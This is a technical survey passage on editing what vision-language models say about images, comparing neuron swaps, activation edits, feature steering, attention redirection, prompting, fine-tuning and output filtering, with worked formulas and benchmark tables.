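Multiplying an image token's state by $L$ gives the combined output all these heads would produce if they attended to that token. The unembedding then turns the result into words. This "verbalization lens" gave fitting words from layer 0, before the language model has processed the image tokens. Krojer and colleagues' results had left open whether the tokens were readable that early.

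To edit a concept, Feucht and colleagues ran this conversion backwards. For a concept $c$ with unembedding vector $u_c$, they looked for the state $v_c$ that the heads would turn into $u_c$:

$$v_c = L^{+} u_c$$

Here $L^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $L$. The matrix $L$ shrinks many directions almost to nothing, so its exact inverse would magnify them enormously. The edit had no effect when it used the exact inverse. The approximate inverse keeps only the directions that $L$ amplifies most, enough to cover 60% of $L$'s energy (the sum of its squared singular values), and sets the rest to zero.

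The edit then changes the state $a$ of every image token at every layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{a \cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}, \qquad a' = a - \lambda\, v_{\text{old}} + \alpha \lambda\, v_{\text{new}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the old concept the token holds. The edit removes that amount and adds the new concept in proportion to $\lambda$, scaled by $\alpha$. In a toy model with two-number states, the vector for "ant" is (2, 0) and the vector for "iPod" is (0, 1).

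| Image token | State | λ | After the edit, α = 1 | After the edit, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | (4, 1) | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 9) |
| Leaf | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Soil | (−1, 2) | −0.5 | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

The leaf token stays the same, as Feucht and colleagues intended, because it contains nothing of the old concept. The soil token shows a side effect that they don't discuss. Its state points slightly away from "ant", so the formula pushes it away from "iPod", and a larger scale pushes it further. The effect is small if most tokens without an ant have a $\lambda$ close to zero.

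### 256 random replacements

Feucht and colleagues tested the edit on 256 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which each picture has a class label such as "tractor". The label was the old concept, and they drew the new one at random from the other labels. Both had to be single tokens. They then asked OpenAI's o4-mini to score each new description from 0 to 10 on four points:

- how prominent the new concept is
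- how prominent the old concept is
- how similar the description is to the original, apart from the two concepts
- how coherent the writing is

For the first two, they report the change from the unedited description.

The edit worked better than the same edit with raw unembedding vectors in place of $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$. This comparison is relevant to neuron editing because a neuron swap also pushes along the difference between two unembedding vectors, though mainly at the last token. At the image tokens, the directions that the heads read apparently match the model's representation of the picture's content better than unembedding vectors do.

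The scale had to be above 1. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the added concept has to override information about the old one that $v_{\text{old}}$ doesn't capture. In a preliminary sweep over 100 images, a scale of 10 changed the rest of the description too much.

The formula may explain part of that damage, assuming each layer receives the edited state from the layer before. If $v_{\text{new}}$ overlaps with $v_{\text{old}}$, adding the new concept puts some of the old one back, and the next layer's edit replaces that too. With an overlap of 0.3 (the component of $v_{\text{new}}$ along $v_{\text{old}}$, as a fraction of $v_{\text{old}}$) and a scale of 4, $\lambda$ grows by a factor of 1.2 at each layer, or about sixfold over ten layers. At a scale of 10, any overlap above 0.1 starts this growth. Related concepts such as "cat" and "monkey" probably overlap more than random pairs do, so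 the swap that works best with neurons could be one of the harder ones here, though labels drawn at random rarely test such pairs.

In the published examples, much of the scene remains after the edit. When Feucht and colleagues replaced "ant" with "iPod" in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the model described a classic iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green plant stem. The iPod had taken on the ant's colour and texture, and the background was still there. When they replaced "tractor" with "revolver" in the 8-billion-parameter model, the wheels, licence plate and driver remained in the image tokens. The model combined them with the new object, describing a surreal picture of a revolver "creatively modified to resemble a full-sized, classic car".

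Two other edits gave less clean results. A snowshoe hare became a "Snowshoe cucumber (Cucumis sativus)", which keeps half of the animal's name and adds the correct Latin name for the vegetable. A pineapple became a "washer/dishwasher part", possibly from a washing machine. "Washer" has several meanings, and the edit can't specify which one. Neuron swaps had the same problem with "light".

The model could have supplied the Latin name from the word "cucumber" alone, which it had already written, so the name is weak evidence that it now recognizes a cucumber in the image. Its answers to questions in a fresh conversation, such as "Is there a hare in this picture?", would be better evidence, but Feucht and colleagues don't report any. The edit might not change those answers. In their appendix, disabling the word-reading heads in the smaller Qwen3-VL didn't affect its answers to yes-or-no questions,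 so the model may answer those by another route that the edit doesn't target.

The average scores don't show how often an edit works, since a 5 for the new concept could mean that half the edits worked perfectly or that all of them half worked. Unlike the published neuron swaps, though, this test used randomly chosen photographs and targets and measured the rest of the description. The directions come from the model's weights and not from any photograph, so each of the 256 images is a new test of whether the edits generalize. Feucht and colleagues edited only Qwen3-VL models, although the lens also worked on two other assistants, including a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

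### Other ways to find a direction

The edit above depends on having a good vector for each concept, and there are other ways to compute one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes edits to the running state that use the transpose of a lens matrix, where Feucht and colleagues use an inverse. For a lens matrix $J$, the vector $J^{\top}u_c$ is the direction in which a small change to the state raises the lens score for $c$ fastest. The inverse instead gives a state that the matrix would turn into $u_c$. One of the paper's edits swaps the amounts of the old and new concepts in the state. Another removes the old concept and adds a scaled average of several directions for the new one.

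A third recipe uses the language model's own state for a word. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, gave the model the name of an object as text and recorded the running state at its last token in one of the layers. With $t$ for that state and $k$ for the state of an image token, their method, ProjectAway, computes

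$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0$$

and leaves the other image tokens alone. It adds nothing in place of the object, so it is a removal. It edits one layer, which was layer 19 in LLaVA 1.5 and layer 1 in InstructBLIP. An $\alpha$ of 1 would remove exactly the part of the state that lies along $t$. Jiang and colleagues used 3.5 in LLaVA, which turns an amount of 2 into −5.

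### Why real objects are hard to remove

Jiang and colleagues designed ProjectAway to remove imagined objects from an assistant's descriptions, and it removed more than 80% of them. They also tested it on objects that were actually in the picture, using 5,000 photographs from MS COCO. When they targeted one object at a time, only 16.2% of real objects disappeared from InstructBLIP's descriptions and 6.9% from LLaVA's. When they targeted all the real objects in a description together, the figures were 15.0% and 8.3%.

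Some of these objects may have disappeared only because the edit disturbed the model. InstructBLIP's descriptions named 14,178 real objects before the joint edit, so a removal rate of 15% means that about 2,100 disappeared. But the total fell by only 314, so about 1,800 other real objects must have appeared. The new descriptions apparently named a somewhat different selection of the objects in the scene. The number of imagined objects also rose, from 4,545 to 5,078. Editing along a random direction would show how much of this turnover any disturbance would cause, but Jiang and colleagues don't report that control.

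Their settings are also poorly suited to removing real objects, because they tuned the layers and the weight to remove imagined objects and rejected settings that removed any real ones from the descriptions. A much higher weight did remove the real objects, but it turned the descriptions into nonsense. Settings tuned for real objects might do better than 7 to 16%.

But editing a single direction may fail. An image token covering a cat holds information about fur, ears and posture as well as whatever matches the word "cat", and later layers can work out the animal from the rest. Neo and colleagues removed objects from LLaVA's descriptions far more often by replacing the image tokens entirely. Attention in layers 15 to 24 carries some of the object information to the answer, so an edit at layer 19 may also come too late for part of it, whereas Feucht and colleagues edited every layer.

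Replacement has a further advantage over removal because it gives the language model something coherent to describe at the edited patches. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about its own edits. After plain removal, the patches remain and the model still has to describe them.

*When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the language model one token per object and no patches. Its test system makes each token by finding the object's outline, averaging the encoder's output inside it, and adding information about position and size. An editor can then remove the cat by deleting its token, or add a monkey by copying a token from another picture. This only works in a system built to accept such tokens. Some traces of the cat may also survive in the other tokens, because the encoder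 can mix information between patches before the averaging.

### Steering with learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of learned directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers train it this way in the hope that each feature will serve one concept. It rebuilds a vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

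where $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is its strength for this vector, and $b$ is a constant. This has the same form as a feed-forward layer's output, which is a sum of activations times write vectors. The difference is that the autoencoder has many more units and uses only a few of them for any one vector.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used sparse autoencoder features to edit descriptions. The autoencoder sat after layer 22 of LLaVA 1.5's image encoder and had about 65,000 features, 64 times the dimension of the encoder's vectors. To edit a concept, the researchers set one feature to a chosen value at every image token and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model, which they left unchanged.

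Raising a feature for pencils changed the short love poem that LLaVA wrote when given a blank white image. The poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually dealt only with pencils. Lowering a feature to a negative value had the opposite effect. In a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries. Similarly, it first described a laptop as a monitor and then left it out.

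Both of these edits are removals, but the paper's only broader measurement is of insertion. LLaVA had to name what was in the image in one word, and the researchers used CLIP to compare that word with the pictures that activate the feature most. With 1,000 features and a blank image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. With ten features and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263. On this measure, a random label for a picture scores 0.185 and a correct one 0.283, so steering raised the average from about a quarter of the way between those scores to about three-quarters or slightly more. Because the test used one-word answers, it didn't measure how steering affects the rest of a description.

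This kind of edit also loses information about concepts it isn't meant to change, because the language model receives an imperfect rebuilt vector at every patch instead of the original. A comparable autoencoder in the same paper recovered 66.8% of the variation in the encoder's vectors. Setting feature $k$ to a value $\alpha$ changes the rebuilt vector by $(\alpha - f_k)\,d_k$, so adding that difference to the original vector would make the same edit without the loss, but the published procedure doesn't do this. It also sets the feature to the same value at every patch, including those that show only the wall behind the knives, whereas the size of Feucht and colleagues' edit depends on what each patch shows.

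Research from 2026 suggests that imprecision is a common problem with steering images through features:

- *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* scored removals and replacements separately for full success, which allows no change beyond the target object, and partial success, where the description gains invented details. Partial successes were more common. The edits often altered the background, and in replacements the new concept often appeared on top of the old one. The researchers also tried restricting the edit to selected patches, and removing the old concept before adding the new one.
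- *CFM* (2026) tried to remove every object category in MS COCO from captions with its own set of named concepts. Success varied widely between categories. On average it was 5 percentage points above a simpler edit that used CLIP's vector for the target word.
- *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained the encoder itself to use sparse features, which removes the need for a separate autoencoder. Suppressing the features for a concept effectively removed it from the output. Boosting a new concept risked corrupting the model, and the paper recommends a moderate strength on only one or two features.

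Editing with autoencoder features also requires a feature for the concept being edited. A neuron swap or a verbalization edit can target any single-token word, but an autoencoder has features only for the concepts it learned, and someone has to find which of the 65,000 features represents monkeys.

### Heads that follow the region being described

The heads that Feucht and colleagues selected convert a patch into words. An editor could also leave the conversion alone and control which patches the heads read. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention follows the part of the image that the assistant is describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

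$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the share of its attention that the head puts on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. The 100 highest-scoring heads, which they call gaze heads, sit mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

To redirect these heads, Gandikota and Bau added a very large number to their attention scores for one panel's image tokens and subtracted it from their scores for all the other panels' tokens. They then asked the model a general question about the strip, and another model judged which panel the answer described. Across 3,000 combinations of strip and target, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. Redirecting 100 random heads from the later layers gave 14.6%, slightly below the one in six expected by chance, and redirecting every head in the model gave 0.9%, because the model's output broke down. Redirecting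 200 gaze heads instead of 100 lowered accuracy to 73.0%.

Redirection also works on ordinary photographs. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to the area around one object in an MS COCO picture and asked what was there, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected random heads. The rate was lower for small objects, at 61.7%.

This edit changes which region the assistant describes, not the word it uses for that region, so it can't turn a cat into a monkey. It could still leave the cat out of the description by keeping the attention heads on the tree. In a similar experiment by Gandikota and Bau, the model listed only objects from the part of a street scene that the heads were fixed on. The description stays true, unlike one that swaps the cat for a monkey.

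A later paper, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives a more precise way to leave something out. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked, for example, for the letters inside every star. They found that gaze heads only carry out the reading, while other heads match the request to the right panels. The model also records how far through the image it has got, in its state at the comma after a written answer. When the researchers copied this state into a run that had not yet written anything, the model skipped a panel in 91.0% of cases, as though it had already reported it. This is a kind of removal, because the model leaves out an item that is still in the picture. The task was synthetic, although the researchers report that the general mechanism also holds for photographs.

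Gaze heads are much weaker in the LLaVA family, where most of the neuron edits took place. The best redirection accuracy was 39.0% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 and 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT, where random heads reached 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that the heads form when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's developers did not do.

### Neurons and the alternatives side by side

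| Edit | What it changes | How long it lasts | Which concepts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron swap (Pan and colleagues) | Write vectors of about five neurons | Until someone restores the weights | Single-token words, starting from a photograph of the old object | Example captions, no success rate |
| Verbalization edit (Feucht and colleagues) | Image tokens at every layer | While switched on | Single-token words, no photograph needed | 256 random replacements with four judged scores |
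| ProjectAway (Jiang and colleagues) | Image tokens at one layer | While switched on | Any object name, removal only | 5,000 photographs, 7 to 16% of real objects removed |
| Feature steering (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*) | One feature in the image encoder | While switched on | Whatever the autoencoder learned | Similarity of one-word answers, two example removals |
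| Gaze redirection (Gandikota and Bau) | Where 100 attention heads look | While switched on | A region, not a concept | 3,000 comic-strip trials with a random-head control, plus photographs |

The verbalization edit has the strongest evidence for replacing one object with another, but nobody has compared it with a neuron swap on the same photographs in the same assistant, so we can't conclude that it works better. Qwen3-VL is also newer and more capable than the LLaVA model that Pan and colleagues edited, and it may handle an odd edit better. Part of the difference between "a white food sleeping in a tree" and the revolver shaped like a car could come from the model rather than the editing method.

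By design, the verbalization edit changes only image tokens, so it can't affect a conversation without a picture, whereas a swapped neuron can act wherever it is active. Damage from several edits also can't build up in the weights, because each edit ends when the editor switches it off.

A neuron swap is the only edit in the table that someone could save into a model and pass on. But a linear edit to the image tokens could become permanent as well. For a fixed pair of concepts, the verbalization edit multiplies each image token by the matrix

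$$M = I + \frac{(\alpha v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,v_{\text{old}}^{\top}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In an assistant like LLaVA, where all image information enters through one adapter, an editor could multiply the adapter's final weights by $M$ once. Every later picture would then pass through the edit, and text would not. This covers only the edit at layer 0, and Feucht and colleagues edited every layer, so the single change might be too weak. The same trick doesn't work for ProjectAway, because its condition that $k \cdot t$ must be positive makes it non-linear.

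## Prompting, fine-tuning and text replacement for the same change

Several methods can make an assistant say "monkey" where it would say "cat" without editing its neurons. A program can replace the word in the finished caption or change the model's choice as it generates each word. A user can ask for the change in the prompt, and a developer can fine-tune the model on captions that already contain it. Editing neurons is worth the effort only if it does something these methods can't.

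### Replacing the word in the finished text

Text replacement changes "cat" to "monkey" in the output. It takes a few lines of code, needs no access to the model and works as long as the code processes the output before the reader sees it. If the rule also covers plurals, it would by construction succeed on all 72 of the swaps by Pan and colleagues counted in earlier sections, and leave the rest of every caption unchanged. The neuron edits succeeded 63 times and left the rest of the caption unchanged 7 times.

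A text replacement rule covers only the word forms that someone lists. A rule that replaces "cat" with "monkey" misses "kitten" and "tabby" unless they are on the list, and it turns "caterpillar" into "monkeyerpillar" unless it matches whole words. Replacing "cat" with "owl" also means changing "a" to "an". The rule leaves the rest of the caption unchanged, so a purring cat becomes a purring monkey.

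The more serious limit is that the assistant itself still answers later questions as before. It says "yes" when asked whether the picture shows a feline. If asked whether there is a cat, it may answer "Yes, there is a cat", which the rule turns into "Yes, there is a monkey". The programmer also has to choose which version of the caption to keep in the conversation history. A follow-up question about "the monkey" will confuse the model if the history has the original caption, but the altered caption contradicts the picture.

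When an edit relabels another animal as "monkey", it is unclear how any method in this section should describe photographs of real monkeys. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with musical instruments. After an edit relabels pictures of a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, as "oboe", the expected answer for a real oboe is undefined. With text replacement, the relabeled animal and real monkeys are both described as "monkey", so the reader can't tell them apart.

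### Changing the word as the model writes it

The model chooses each token by its logit, so a program can add a fixed amount to some logits before the choice:

$$y'_t = y_t + b_t$$

A very large negative $b_t$ for "cat" blocks that word, and a positive $b_t$ for "monkey" boosts that one. In the toy model from the first section, "cat" had 7 points and "monkey" 6.5, so either blocking "cat" or adding 1 to "monkey" would produce "monkey". With a real vocabulary, blocking "cat" may well produce "kitten" instead. A constant boost also makes the model output "monkey" wherever that word trails the top word by less than the boost, including for pictures of dogs.

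A conditional rule avoids both faults. Whenever the model is about to write "cat", the program writes "monkey" and lets the model continue from there. If the tokenizer splits "monkey" into several tokens, the program writes all of them. If it splits the word being replaced, the program has to wait for the last token and then go back and replace them all, because the first token could also start another word.

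The rule needs access to the logits, or at least to the output token by token, and applies only while it is switched on. It doesn't change the text before the replaced word or any answer in which the model never chooses "cat". The words after the replacement can change because the model continues from a caption that now contains "monkey". Neuron swaps can change later words in the same way.

A neuron swap has much the same direct effect on the logits as the conditional rule, but it acts whenever the edited neurons are active, while the rule acts exactly when "cat" comes next.

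### Asking for the change in the prompt

An instruction could read: "Describe the image. Wherever you would write 'cat', write 'monkey', and change nothing else." It adds a few dozen tokens to each request and applies as long as it stays in the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so requests without it are unaffected.

A capable assistant can extend the instruction to "cats", "kitten" or the German "Katze" without a list, and the user can limit its scope in words, for example to image descriptions. This is a clear advantage over all the methods that work on tokens. But the assistant may ignore the instruction, apply it to the wrong things or explain it in the caption ("a white monkey, which is really a cat"), and a later message can cancel it.

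Examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer, can replace or support the instruction. If every example includes a picture, the prompt quickly becomes long. In LLaVA 1.5, eight such examples take 4,608 image tokens, not counting the text. Examples can also teach unintended patterns, so eight short captions about animals may lead the assistant to write short captions about animals.

### Retraining on altered captions

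Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. For the swap, a developer could have the assistant caption many photographs of cats, then replace the word "cat" in those captions and train on the result. The training set would also include unchanged captions of other things, so that the model learns not to change how it describes them.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

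$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix $W$ and a rank of 8, they contain 81,920 numbers in total, compared with 26.2 million in $W$. For this one matrix, that is about three times as many numbers as in a five-neuron swap.

Either kind of training needs a graphics processor and takes minutes or hours. The result lasts until someone restores the old weights or, with LoRA, unloads the added weights. Any other output may also change, as Li and colleagues found when they retrained assistants without a penalty for drift. But training can cover cases that the neuron swap misses, such as plurals, split words and other wordings of the request, if the examples contain them.

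### A benchmark for correcting captions

*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to compare several of these methods on image descriptions. Half of its benchmark, MMEdit, consists of questions about images and the other half of captions. The caption half uses pictures from MS COCO that an assistant captioned badly, and an edit succeeds if the assistant then produces the correct caption. The target is a whole, true sentence, so the benchmark doesn't test word swaps such as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree", which is false and differs from the original by one word.

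For generality, Cheng and colleagues replaced the request with one of 20 hand-written alternatives. For locality, they asked general-knowledge questions without images and unrelated questions with images, and counted how many answers stayed the same. The caption half has 1,000 test cases. They edited BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with two kinds of fine-tuning, with examples in the prompt and with three dedicated editors:

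- MEND uses a trained network to turn the fine-tuning gradient for one example into a better-behaved weight change.
- Knowledge Editor also uses a trained network to predict the weight change.
- SERAC leaves the assistant alone and stores the edits in a separate memory. A classifier decides whether a new question falls under a stored edit, and if it does, a small second model answers.

All figures are percentages.

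| Assistant | Method | Exact caption | Correct tokens | Exact caption, other wording | Text answers kept | Image answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Fine-tuning, vision block | 18.9 | 79.3 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 8.4 |
| | Fine-tuning, last layer | 16.6 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 7.1 |
| | Examples in the prompt | 93.8 | 96.7 | 69.4 | 49.0 | 3.0 |
| | Knowledge Editor | 0.3 | 50.5 | 0.1 | 88.3 | 49.5 |
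| | SERAC | 98.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| | MEND | 80.0 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 94.5 | 70.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Fine-tuning, vision block | 3.1 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 |
| | Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.0 | 65.4 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 12.7 |
| | Examples in the prompt | 77.0 | 90.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 4.7 |
| | Knowledge Editor | 75.5 | 97.6 | 67.8 | 97.2 | 69.9 |
| | SERAC | 97.3 | 99.8 | 74.6 | 99.9 | 7.2 |
| | MEND | 80.8 | 96.6 | 78.6 | 98.4 | 75.3 |

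Fine-tuning does badly here. Examples in the prompt do well on the caption itself but change nearly all answers to unrelated questions about images. This low locality is partly because the examples stay in the prompt when an unrelated question is asked. A program that detected that the question was unrelated could leave them out.

The column for correct tokens would be useless for judging a swap. "A white cat sleeping in a tree" already shares six of its seven words with the target caption, so an unedited model would score 86%. Exact match is too strict, because it counts a caption with the right animal and one changed adjective as a failure. The fine-tuning results are also weak evidence about swaps, since training changed only one part of the model (the last layer, or the module that condenses the image for the language model) and the model had to learn a whole new sentence. Changing one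 word in a sentence that the model already produces should be easier.

### Later benchmarks and the first neuron editors

Later benchmarks moved from captions to facts. VLKEB (2024) added a test of whether an edit carries over to related questions, and *Hybrid-DMKG* (2025) extended it to questions that need several reasoning steps. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) kept the MMEdit tasks but made 10 or 20 edits in a row. *MedMKEB* (2025) covers medical images, and *MMKU-Bench* (2026) updates to visual knowledge. VLKEB and *MMKE-Bench* (2025) are closer to the cat swap than MMEdit is, in that they replace a true label with a plausible false one.

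The ranking of the ordinary methods changes from one benchmark to the next. In *MMKE-Bench*, putting examples in the prompt gave the best results on nearly every task in three assistants. Fine-tuning the language model did about as well as, or better than, SERAC, MEND and Knowledge Editor. All the methods fell short when a question required applying the edited knowledge to new content.

Fu and colleagues add neuron-level editors to the comparison. They tested FiNE and their own DECODE alongside fine-tuning, SERAC and examples in the prompt, using a version of *MMKE-Bench* they adapted to test each fact with and without an image. They average six scores: success, generality and locality, each measured on text-only questions and on questions with images. A caption swap shouldn't affect text-only conversations, so the table also gives an average that leaves out text-only success and generality.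 Fu and colleagues don't report this second average.

| Method | InstructBLIP, all six | InstructBLIP, four | LLaVA 1.5, all six | LLaVA 1.5, four | Qwen-VL, all six | Qwen-VL, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.4 | 62.9 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 51.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 4.9 | 3.1 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 52.2 | 41.5 |
| SERAC | 73.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 99.7 | 72.9 | 98.4 |
| FiNE | 64.1 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 |
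| DECODE | 75.7 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Across all six scores taken together, FiNE is behind both fine-tuning and SERAC in every assistant, while DECODE is ahead of them, though by only 1.3 points in InstructBLIP. Fine-tuning has almost perfect success (98 to 100%) but very poor locality, down to 0.7 for text in Qwen-VL. SERAC is far ahead on the four scores that matter for a caption swap. It answers only 27 to 28% of text-only questions with the new fact, which Fu and colleagues count against it but which is desirable for a caption swap. SERAC is essentially a more elaborate text replacement, with a classifier in place of the word match.

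The scores depend heavily on the test. SERAC kept 7% of its answers about unrelated images unchanged in MMEdit, but its image locality is 98 to 100 in Fu and colleagues' tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to training SERAC without any constraint on image locality. The two papers also measure locality differently, as MMEdit counts identical outputs and Fu and colleagues measure how similar the outputs are.

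Examples in the prompt score poorly in this table, mostly because of the exact-match rule. For questions with an image, InstructBLIP gave the exact answer 4% of the time and LLaVA 13%. Under a looser rule, which the paper calls "sub-string match" in one place and "semantic match" in another, the figures were 63% and 74%. These two assistants probably gave the new answer with other words added. For Qwen-VL, the looser rule made no difference.

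### Prompting against internal steering in text

The largest comparison between prompting and internal edits, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), involves no images. It tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

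For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which was placed before the request. The trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The internal methods were tried at 14 strengths, and the best strength for each concept was chosen on half of the ten test requests and measured on the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets 0.

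| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to the running state) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

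Prompting beat the autoencoder feature in 94.5% of comparisons overall, and the gap between prompting and the internal methods was much wider in the larger model. Raising the strength of an internal edit always made the answers fit the request less well.

Later results have narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the autoencoder features did badly because their labels were poor. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums then performed about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in production.

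*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt changes the model's internal states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Common steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate it, and these outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

Fine-tuning also does better with carefully chosen settings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same kind of test in Gemma-2-2B, after trying four training rates. That is higher than the 0.71 for prompting in the table, but the two papers may differ in other details, so it isn't settled which method works better, at least for small models. There is stronger evidence that both beat simple steering with autoencoder features.

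Adding a concept to an answer is still a different task from swapping one concept for another. A model that turns every caption into a story about monkeys could do well on two of the three *AxBench* scores, and none of the three penalises changes to the rest of the answer.

### The same comparison with pictures

Research on vision-language assistants found a different result, but on a different task. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make assistants more accurate on questions about spatial relations and counting. They computed directions from the text-only language model inside each assistant and added them to the assistant's running state. For prompting, they had GPT-4o write 30 instructions and kept the one that worked best on training questions. The table gives accuracy on spatial relations,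 with the best result for the direction from average states.

| Assistant | Unchanged | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.7% |

On counting, prompting changed accuracy by −0.7 to +1.3 points, while the best steering method for each assistant raised it by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The steering results are somewhat inflated because they use the best of three choices of tokens.

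These results probably don't apply to the cat swap. Telling the assistant to look harder at left and right doesn't give it an ability it lacked, whereas telling it to write "monkey" gives it the whole answer. In the paper's one small experiment closer to a swap, adding a direction for "red" at the image tokens made PaliGemma2-10B call a yellow-orange image orange and then, at higher strengths, red. That experiment has no prompting baseline.

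Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *SteerVLM*, that prompting becomes less effective when an assistant has to combine text with images. They instead train a small module, 0.14% of the assistant's size, that adjusts the running state towards one attitude and away from its opposite, such as towards finding volunteering fulfilling and away from finding it obligatory. But the training responses came from a larger assistant, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted to take the desired attitude, so prompting evidently works well enough in a large model to produce training data for a smaller one.

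Most experiments that edit objects in captions did not compare the edit with a prompt, though they could have. *SAE++* (2026) inserted and suppressed concepts in captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, and compared each edited caption with the unedited one and with one produced by editing a random feature. All the captions used the same request, so generating one more caption per image, with an instruction to mention or avoid the concept, would have supplied a prompting baseline. *CFM* and *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* also compare their methods with other internal methods.

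### Where an internal edit could be worth its cost

No published study appears to compare a neuron-level caption swap with prompting, fine-tuning, a decoding rule or text replacement on the same photographs. The comparison below is therefore inferred from how the methods work and from the related tests above.

The neuron swap is hard to justify for changing a word in captions. Text replacement is more reliable and leaves the rest of the caption unchanged, a decoding rule lets the sentence adapt to the new word, and a prompt handles synonyms, all without changing the weights. For a lasting change, the natural alternative is fine-tuning on altered captions, which also covers plurals and several wordings at once.

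People who download a model get any changes made to its weights, but not the developer's filters or prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a neuron swap would have to need less data and computation or cause fewer side effects. It needs only one photograph, with no training set, and the calculation is quick. However, FiNE's locality was low, though better than fine-tuning's. Changes that users can't see are also a risk, and Fu and colleagues warn that the same techniques could be used to plant misinformation or hidden changes in behaviour. People who can only reach a model through a company's interface can't use their method or any other neuron edit.

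Users who resist the change can override an instruction with a later message, but they can't change an edited write vector that way. If the developer controls the output, a filter is just as hard to override and is easier to check. The edit has an advantage only when users run the model themselves, and they can then also retrain it.

Replacing a word in the output reveals nothing about how the model produced it. Editing a neuron and watching the caption tests whether that neuron can influence the word. Jørgensen and Hansen give the same reason for steering with features, arguing that a successful edit is evidence that a feature's label is right. When the purpose is to study the mechanism, the damage to the rest of the caption is part of the result.

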